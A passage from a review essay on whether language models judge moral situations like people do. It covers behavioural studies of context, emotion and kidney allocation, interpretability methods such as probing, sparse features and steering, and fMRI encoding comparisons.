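These differences go beyond the problem Grizzard's team found, in which models ranked acts correctly but scored them wrongly. Stretching or shifting a model's scale could correct scores that are consistently too high, but it could not turn a rise of 2.60 points into no change without erasing every other difference on that scale.

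The evidence that models differ from people is stronger for some models than for others. The human change of −0.01 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −0.50 to 0.48, because the 125 participants were divided among four versions of the story. Llama's rise of 0.65 is not far above that range, but the other four models rose by at least 1.74. An average change near zero could also hide disagreement among participants, if some thought Bauer helped patients by speaking out and others thought silence helped the team.

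High correlations would have hidden all this. Across the four versions of the story, each model's average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller human sample at 0.90 to 0.95, but four averages are too few for a correlation to mean much. Llama's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated staying silent (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08) almost the same.

Wu and Dreher also found that, among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and for what Bauer did. In the models, the change ranged from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini, which narrowly missed the threshold. These figures are less reliable than the ones in the table because ratings that hardly vary can distort this kind of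 analysis, and between 45% and 71% of the models' responses gave the top score to all three questions about duty.

Wu and Dreher warn that these are associations between ratings made at the same time and do not reveal the computations behind them. A person might notice hostility and then think less of Bauer, or might dislike Bauer and then infer hostility, as Alicke's theory would suggest. Both sequences would produce the same association. An experiment could distinguish them by stating the motive in the story, for example by telling half the participants that Bauer has a long-standing grudge against Schmitt. If hostility affects the character judgment, participants told of the grudge should rate Bauer's character lower, and researchers could test whether models do the same.

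The comparison between the two human samples is weaker. People who read that they had later heard about the fraud rated duty in Bauer's actions 0.34 points lower, while the models' ratings changed by no more than 0.07 points in either direction. But the second sample was also about 16 years older on average and came from a different source, so the wording may not have caused the difference. Changing an invented respondent's age by the same 16 years moved the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. A few personal details seem to do little to make a model answer like a different person.

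### Context and emotion

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied three kinds of detail that make people more willing to break a moral rule. They wrote versions of 302 dilemmas that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close to the agent. In one dilemma, a gang's hostages became the agent's family. They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025, and averaged the results over three question formats and both orders of the options.

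All three kinds of detail made nearly every model more likely to choose to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect:

| Added detail | Change in people's choices |
|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | +8.3 points |
| Vivid suffering | +10.5 points |
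| Close relationship | +12.2 points |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the contexts that matter most to people differ from those that matter most to models, but the survey is too small to confirm this. If every participant judged all 20 dilemmas, each version received about 660 answers, and a four-point gap between two versions could easily arise by chance.

They also asked whether details that moved people a lot in a particular dilemma moved a model a lot in the same dilemma. They report 18 correlations, covering the best-matching model from each of six developers. Only three exceed 0.45, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with 20 dilemmas. But even a perfect model might not have done much better, because the human data were noisy. With about 33 people judging each version of a dilemma, the measured human shift would typically be off by about 12 points, as large as the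 average shift itself. The finding that a model can match people's original verdicts but not their shifts may be right, but confirming it would take a much larger survey.

Emotion could also sway models and people differently. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to first-person accounts of disputed acts, such as "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" (instead of adopting one from a shelter). Seven models rated the acceptability of 4,678 acts from 1 to 7, with a positive feeling, a negative feeling or no feeling added.

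| Rater | Positive feeling | Negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The small models' judgments changed most. In another set of stories, adding a feeling led models to rate unreasonable claims above reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. The effect also depended on the feeling. Remorse, though negative, made the models rate acts as more acceptable, perhaps because it is often grounds for forgiveness in their training text.

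Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' pattern, but the human figures come from only four people, who rated 100 acts each. With a negative feeling added, one person's average rating fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85, so the average of the four is weak evidence about people in general. Each person also rated all three versions of every act and may have noticed what was changing.

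The experiment doesn't test Haidt's or Greene's claims about emotion either. Their theories concern what the judge feels, while these stories describe what the agent feels. A reader who is told that the agent acted with remorse learns about the agent's attitude to the act, and could use that information without feeling anything.

### Combining acts and attributes

A model could respond to each individual factor as people do but combine the factors differently. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's judgment of a person follows from its judgments of the person's acts. Ten leading models from 2025 and 2026 repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better. The researchers turned these choices into ratings using the Elo system from chess, in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. They first rated 229 single acts,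 then 160 people who had each done two of those acts.

The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people who did them. The main exception involved extreme virtue, such as running into a burning building to save a stranger. The act ratings added up to almost the same total for people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong (2,119) as for people with two minor virtues (2,120), but all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average.

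Twenty-five people judged ten of the comparisons. In five, one person's acts had a much higher total, and participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. In the other five, which set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues, they agreed 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that people were divided while all ten models favoured the same person.

That contrast may be smaller than it looks. A ranking shows which person came out ahead but not by how much, and a lead of 35 Elo points usually means winning about 55% of the time. The models' individual choices may therefore have been divided too, although ratings based on about 15 comparisons per person are only a rough guide. In all five comparisons, a majority of participants favoured the same person as the models.

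The design can't show whether models add the values of acts or average them, because every person being judged had done exactly two things. Each average is therefore half the total, and both rules rank people in the same order. Comparing people with different numbers of acts would distinguish the two rules, in models and in human judges. For example, if an extreme virtue is worth 10 and a minor virtue 2, someone who has done both has a higher total than someone who has done only the first (12 against 10) but a lower average (6 against 10).

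Kidney allocation provides a similar test with better human data. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the choices that people had faced in three earlier studies. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose as people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When the patients differed only in how many dependent relatives they had, some models chose differently from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured the patient with fewer.

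Models differed more from people when the attributes favored different patients. In one study, 289 people chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age first, but could choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

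Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to a lexicographic rule, which decides by the most important attribute and looks at the next only to break a tie. People's choices look more like Procedure A, in which a large advantage on one feature can make up for a disadvantage on another. But the same adding procedure can produce both patterns:

| Points for | Like people | Like DeepSeek |
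|---|---|---|
| Being young | 3 | 4 |
| Drinking rarely | 2 | 2 |
| Being otherwise healthy | 2 | 1 |

With the first set of weights, an old patient with both other advantages scores 4 and beats a young patient with neither, who scores 3. With the second set, the young patient wins 4 to 3, and a young patient will always beat an old one. So the models may use a different procedure from people, or the same procedure with different weights. Testing a smaller age gap would help to tell which. If one patient were 50 and the other 51, a judge who added up points for each year could choose the older patient because the younger one drank heavily, while a strict lexicographic judge would still choose the younger.

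The models also showed much less indecision. In the first set of comparisons, 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of choices by the models for which Dickerson and colleagues give figures. This difference is weak evidence about how individuals decide, because completely decisive people can still disagree with each other. Another version measured individual indecision more directly by letting respondents flip a coin, which people did regularly and the models rarely did. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference overall. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, as suggesting that people may flip a coin because they do not want to accept agency. If so, indecision may have more to do with responsibility than with how closely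 matched the patients are.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. When the coin was available, the trained models learned roughly how often people are undecided, but not in which cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

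### What a mismatch or a match can show

A reliable mismatch shows that a model, as tested, doesn't give a factor the same weight as people do, but it doesn't show why. The model might misread the story, as GPT-3.5 often did in the test of stakes. It might represent the factor correctly but give it no weight. Or its training as a chatbot might change a verdict that would otherwise have been human-like. Researchers can check the first possibility by asking the model factual questions about the story, and the last by comparing versions with and without the chatbot training.

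If models ignore the difference between means and side effects, this mismatch with people shows that a system can agree with people about many ordinary cases without using that difference. People may still rely on it, so such a mismatch does not count against a theory of human judgment.

A match between a model and people on one factor is weak evidence of a shared process, since the model has a fair chance of matching the direction of the effect by luck. The probability of matching the direction of five unrelated effects by luck is only 1 in 32. The main rival explanation, however, is that the model's training text describes the best-known effects. The most useful factors to test are therefore ones that nobody has yet published on, with people and models tested at the same time.

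Even then, a match would mainly show that the same information affects both sets of verdicts. To learn how a judge combines that information, researchers have to look at interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Harm adds 2 points to Procedure A's running total whether or not the agent intended it, but in Procedure B it matters only if there was intent. Models seem to be weakest at reproducing interactions. Wu and Dreher cite a replication by Ziyan Cui and others of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions, and often exaggerated the size of effects.

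### Whether a model's stated reasons help

Researchers might hope to avoid these inferences by asking a model to explain its verdict, and explanations can help them check how it understood a story. Nie and colleagues read four models' explanations for ten wrong answers each on moral stories. An early GPT-3 model got the facts wrong in three of its ten, Claude in two, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in none. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed from people.

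A model's explanation is much poorer evidence of what produced its verdict. Wu and Dreher cite two earlier papers for the point that a model's stated reasons need not reflect the information that shaped its answer. The bias towards "no" illustrates the problem. If a model advises against acting under one wording and in favour of it under another, an accurate explanation would have to mention the wording, not only duties and consequences.

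People often can't say what their moral judgments depend on, so a model's giving the same reasons as people is not strong evidence that they share a process. It would be stronger evidence if the same factor influenced both the model and people and neither mentioned it, provided that the training text did not describe people's failure to mention it.

Reasons that a model writes before its verdict can affect the verdict, because they become part of the input from which the model produces it. MoralCoT relies on this. But the written steps may still make little difference. When Sauter and Schirmer turned on the built-in reasoning of newer models, which they had turned off for their main tests, the results hardly changed. Researchers can test a particular step by altering it, for example by replacing "the death was a side effect" with "the death was a means", and then having the model continue.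 If the verdict stays the same, that step probably did not decide it.

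## Evidence from inside language models and from brain scans

Given an accident, Procedures A and B both return "not wrong", but their intermediate steps differ. Procedure A keeps a running total of 2, while Procedure B records only a "no" to the question about intent. Researchers can look for such differences inside an openly available language model. They can't look inside a person in the same way, but they can compare a model's internal activity with brain scans of people reading the same stories.

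### Probing, sparse features and steering

A language model splits text into fragments called tokens. Each layer then produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Probing tests whether a model's activations contain particular information. A researcher gives the model stories about intentional and accidental harm, then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds using only the activations. If the classifier works on new stories, the activations carry information about intent, but that information may not affect the model's verdict. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide to methods, therefore treats probing as correlational evidence and compares interventions on a model to studies of brain lesions.

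Single units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first, tries to separate these. It approximates the activations h as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and b is a constant. For any given text, nearly all the fᵢ are 0. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis. If a feature is active during moral stories, that shows only a correlation between the feature and those stories.

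Steering is a causal test. It adds a direction v to the activations while the model is running, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Two other interventions are patching, which copies some activations from one run of the model into another, and ablation, which removes them. Steering and patching test whether changing some activations is enough to change a verdict, while ablation tests whether the model needs them. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model decided how much money to share with another player. Patching in features from a run with a generous prompt made it give more under a selfish prompt, and the reverse made it give less. Strong steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the verdict may change because of a direction that the model never normally uses.

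### Moral foundations in 14 models

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to a rival theory, all these concerns reduce to perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights, both before and after each model was trained as a chatbot.

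They used about 200 short vignettes for each foundation and a similar set about breaches of social convention. For example, the direction for care was the average activation on the care vignettes minus the average on a comparison set. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, measuring how far along each direction the posts lay.

Before chatbot training, every model separated every foundation from the social-convention baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. This suggests that training on ordinary text is enough to produce the directions. But the separation is modest. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.71 means that a random moral item scores higher than a random baseline item about 69% of the time, and a gap of 0.16 means about 55%. Yu and colleagues also reported each result at the layer where the separation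 was greatest, which makes the separation look larger than it is across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B before chatbot training, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers on average.

The steering results are stronger. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's agreement with questionnaire items about that foundation rose steadily as steering increased, and fell when steering was reversed. For four models, Yu and colleagues also steered with the ten sparse features closest to each direction, which had a larger effect than the whole direction in 17 of 20 combinations. Some features were fairly specific, with separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. GPT-5.1 described the features and people checked the descriptions, but Yu and colleagues rely mainly on the steering results.

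They conclude that the results support theories in which moral judgment involves several distinct concerns. This goes further than the evidence, because stories about disobedience and stories about injured animals differ in topic. A model would represent them differently even if its verdicts on both depended only on detected harm. The questionnaire also measures which values a model's answers favor in general, so the experiment doesn't show that these directions help produce a verdict on a particular act.

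### Whether the machinery is specifically moral

A model component that changes moral verdicts might also change other verdicts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns morality, calls for an evaluation, and contains the word "morally". A component could be responding to any of these.

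To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or two. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involved prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. The rest described things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

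The study concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each pair, the researchers ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version, and measured how far the answer moved. They called this effect e and calculated each head's share of the total:

share of head h = |eₕ| / (sum of |e| over all heads)

In each of 14 models, researchers took the ten attention heads that had appeared most linked to morality in an earlier search. The ratio of these heads' share on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. In prompts with "morally", removing the ten heads' output reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard test of moral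 judgment, removing their output eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

The heads may not be specific to judging conduct. In prompts without "morally", the heads had the same share for pairs in which something good or bad merely happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

The sparse features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase, and were nearly inactive when the word was removed. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing moral vignettes with breaches of convention written in the same format.

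Liga and colleagues' results also illustrate why probing isn't enough. A classifier given only the output of the ten heads could tell which of the five standards a pair involved 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a classifier given the output of ten random heads did just as well. The information was widely available, yet the ten heads contributed about as much whichever standard applied. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts, but only by 2–11%.

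The two studies are compatible, because a model can represent what kind of wrong an act is and still evaluate different kinds with largely the same mechanisms. This gives psychologists an example of a system that can evidently judge cruelty and bad manners without a separate mechanism for morality. It bears on Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's question of whether moral judgment is a distinct kind of process, but people may be organised differently. The phrases were also very short, and removing the ten heads left most of the models' preferences intact. Neither study shows how a model combines harm with intent, which is what would distinguish A from B.

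### Framing in a Llama model

The wording of a dilemma may also affect which parts of a model become active. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave the model 54 prompts. Seventeen were dilemmas, policy questions or questions about ethics itself, and six were role-playing scenarios. The other 31 were trolley problems that set one life against five and varied either the switching mechanism or the people's identities. A tool called Transluce listed the model's most active neurons, with an AI-written description of what each one responds to.

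About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. The first ethics-related neuron typically came third in the list for trolley problems, compared with ninth for the other prompts. Some of the top neurons had descriptions related to the setting, such as the switching mechanism. But Dasdan and colleagues detected no difference in the ranking of ethics-related neurons between trolley problems that varied the mechanism and those that varied the people. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11.

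Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that a prompt's surface vocabulary selects a family of features, and that the model then works out its answer within that frame. They studied one model, kept one response per prompt, did not check whether the neuron descriptions held for these stories, and did not intervene on any neuron. A neuron for levers may be active only because the story mentions a lever, and have no influence on the verdict. But a neuron described as responding to injuries could be important to the moral judgment without being counted as ethics-related. Patching the lever neurons' activations from one version of the story into another would test whether they affect the verdict.

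### How an encoding model works

The usual way to compare a language model with the brain is an encoding model. People read or hear some text in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The language model receives the same text. The researcher then predicts each voxel's response, ŷ, as a weighted sum of the model's activations x:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

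Linear regression finds the weights from part of the data. It usually penalizes large weights, because a language model can supply thousands of activations for an experiment with only dozens of stories. With so many weights, an ordinary regression could fit even random noise perfectly. The researcher therefore uses the regression to predict responses to text it has not seen, correlates the predictions with the measured responses, and compares the correlation with the noise ceiling, which is the best achievable. If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.5, the model reaches 60% of the ceiling. Yamins and colleagues scored vision networks in much the same way.

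*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 25 language models and brain scans of people reading or hearing ordinary sentences and stories, including a chapter of Harry Potter. Training models to follow instructions improved their fit to the scans by 6.2% on average, though some large models may have been close to the noise ceiling without it.

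### Training language models on scans of moral judgment

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict brain scans of people making moral judgments. The scans came from a project on intentional and accidental wrongs, which used 60 vignettes. Some involved harm, some involved "purity" violations such as incest, and others were neutral. Participants saw the background, action, outcome and intent in turn, then rated how wrong the behaviour was from 1 to 4. These details come from *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, in which Hopp, Youk and colleagues reused scans from the same project.

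Karpov and colleagues gave each language model an extra output layer that predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions. They trained models on the scans, on everyday moral scenarios from ETHICS, or on both. The table compares average accuracy on ETHICS after training with and without the scans. It also compares the average brain score (the correlation on held-out scans) before any extra training and after training on both the scans and ETHICS.

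| Model | Accuracy, ETHICS only | Accuracy, ETHICS and scans | Brain score before | Brain score after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The scans did not consistently improve accuracy, and no form of training significantly improved the brain scores. DeBERTa's apparent drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a real decline, because it comes from comparing three training runs with nine, and results varied widely between runs. Brain scores were no better in regions linked to morality, language and understanding other minds than in visual regions, which Karpov and colleagues had included as a control because they expected no improvement there.

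This attempt failed, but that is weak evidence that brains and language models judge differently. The models all had fewer than a billion weights, and 60 short stories are very little training data. Training on more scans can change a language model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) used long recordings of people reading stories, with 1,211 to 4,028 brain images per person. Training models to predict the scans improved their language abilities, especially with grammar and meaning. Models trained to predict the scans badly did worse on a set of more than 200 language tests than models given the same training with the scans in shuffled order.

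A moral version of this experiment should include the shuffled scans and an equal number of scans of people reading non-moral stories. If real scans from moral and non-moral stories improved a model's moral judgments equally, the benefit would probably come from better language processing.

### The language-comprehension confound

Language models predict the brain's response to text of any kind, so we should expect them to predict responses to moral vignettes well even if they have nothing in common with the process that produces a moral verdict. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), three people simply listened to 20 hours of speech, and the predictions for many voxels had correlations above 0.7 with the measured responses.

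The fit between language models and brain responses may not depend on much comprehension. Feghhi and Hadidi (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that three simple features largely explained the scores of trained models on one dataset: the length of a sentence, its position, and a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores context. They also showed that randomly mixing training and test data can severely distort the scores. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other, and a trivial predictor based only on this similarity outperformed the language models. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), which tested listeners in Mandarin, English and French, also attributes the match more to stable representations, such as those of word meaning, than to shared computations.

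Moral vignettes also involve people, and brain activity that responds to people could easily be mistaken for moral processing unless the comparison stories involve people too. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) predicted brain responses from sparse features instead of a language model's raw activations, to see what drove each prediction. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences. For some voxels, the unexpectedness of the words predicted the response as well as the model's features did. Another group of voxels responded to content about people.

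These problems affect a later study of moral judgment, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025). Karami and colleagues compared the pattern of differences between moral foundations in language models with the pattern in people's brains. The models' middle layers most closely matched the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, and activity in those layers predicted people's ratings of wrongness. The researchers infer a "shared computational substrate for moral evaluation". But a brain and a model could show the same pattern because both represent what the stories are about, even if they don't evaluate anything in the same way.

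Researchers could separate judgment from comprehension by keeping the text the same and changing the task. Participants could rate how wrong an act was in half the trials and how easy it was to picture in the other half. A model of moral judgment should predict how the brain's response changes between tasks, whereas a model of reading alone would not be expected to. But people may judge an act even when nobody asks them to, so finding no change would be inconclusive.

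Researchers could instead keep the task the same and change one fact. In one version of the salad story, "you" know the spinach is contaminated, and in the other you don't. The encoding model would have to predict the difference between the two brain responses, which excludes nearly everything the stories share. That difference could reflect knowledge in general rather than guilty knowledge, so the experiment would also need harmless pairs, in which you know or don't know that your grandmother likes walnuts.

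A statistical control can supplement either design. The researcher predicts the scans once from language features alone and once from language and moral features together, then subtracts the shares of variance explained:

unique moral contribution = R²(language + moral) − R²(language)

If the language features explain 20% of the variance and the two sets together explain 21%, the moral features add only one percentage point, however much they explain on their own. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used this subtraction to rule out the sound and pace of speech as explanations for their results. The language set for a moral study should include sentence length, word meanings, unexpectedness and the presence of people. Suitable data may already exist, since *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection*, by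 Hopp, Youk and colleagues, combines four fMRI studies of moral judgment with 152 participants.

### Scans that test a hand-written model's variables

A hand-written model offers a more direct test, because each of its variables has a stated meaning. Researchers fit the model's formula to each person's choices, calculate its variables for every decision, and look for voxels whose activity rises and falls with them. Qu, Bénistant and Dreher (2022) review this approach in *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning* and describe it as still rare in research on morality.

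One of their examples concerns guilt. An investor entrusts money to someone, who then decides how much to return. The value of each option is

V = w × money kept − θ × (E − money returned)

where E is what the person thinks the investor expects, w is the weight of their own gain, and θ is their aversion to guilt. Suppose the person holds 20 units, E is 10 and w is 1. Returning 10 is worth 10. Returning 5 is worth 15 − 5θ, so someone with a θ of 1.5 values it at 7.5 and returns the full 10, while someone with a θ of 0.5 values it at 12.5 and keeps the extra money. The guilt term gives a definite prediction for every decision, and a brain region that computes it should be more active when the shortfall is larger.

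This test uses one number per decision, while an encoding model may use thousands, so it is far less able to fit irrelevant properties of the text. It can still mislead, because a brain region that tracks the guilt term might respond to any gap between expectation and outcome, much as the Zurich students' moral choices may have engaged general social understanding. The tasks in this tradition, including those that trade money for another person's pain, also mostly involve participants' own choices, so they provide less evidence about how people judge others.

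Brain scans of people considering moral vignettes can also test named variables, though usually simpler ones. Using scans from the same project as Karpov and colleagues, Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that different harm violations produced similar patterns of activity in the precuneus, near the top and back of the brain, while different purity violations produced similar patterns in part of the left frontal lobe. Hopp and colleagues derived a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong people will say an act is. Even without visual areas, its predictions correlated with ratings at 0.39 to 0.54 in three further samples. Such a pattern can help locate information about the verdict, but it doesn't show how the brain computed the verdict from harm and intent.

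A language model could extend these tests by estimating from each story how strongly the agent intended the harm and how bad the harm was, as the neuro-symbolic system of Kwon and colleagues does for other variables. Procedure A would predict a signal that follows the weighted total, even in accidents where the verdict is "not wrong". Procedure B would predict that harm has no effect on the verdict process when intent is absent. The language features would serve as the control, so a region would count as evidence for A only if the total predicted its activity better than the words of the story did.
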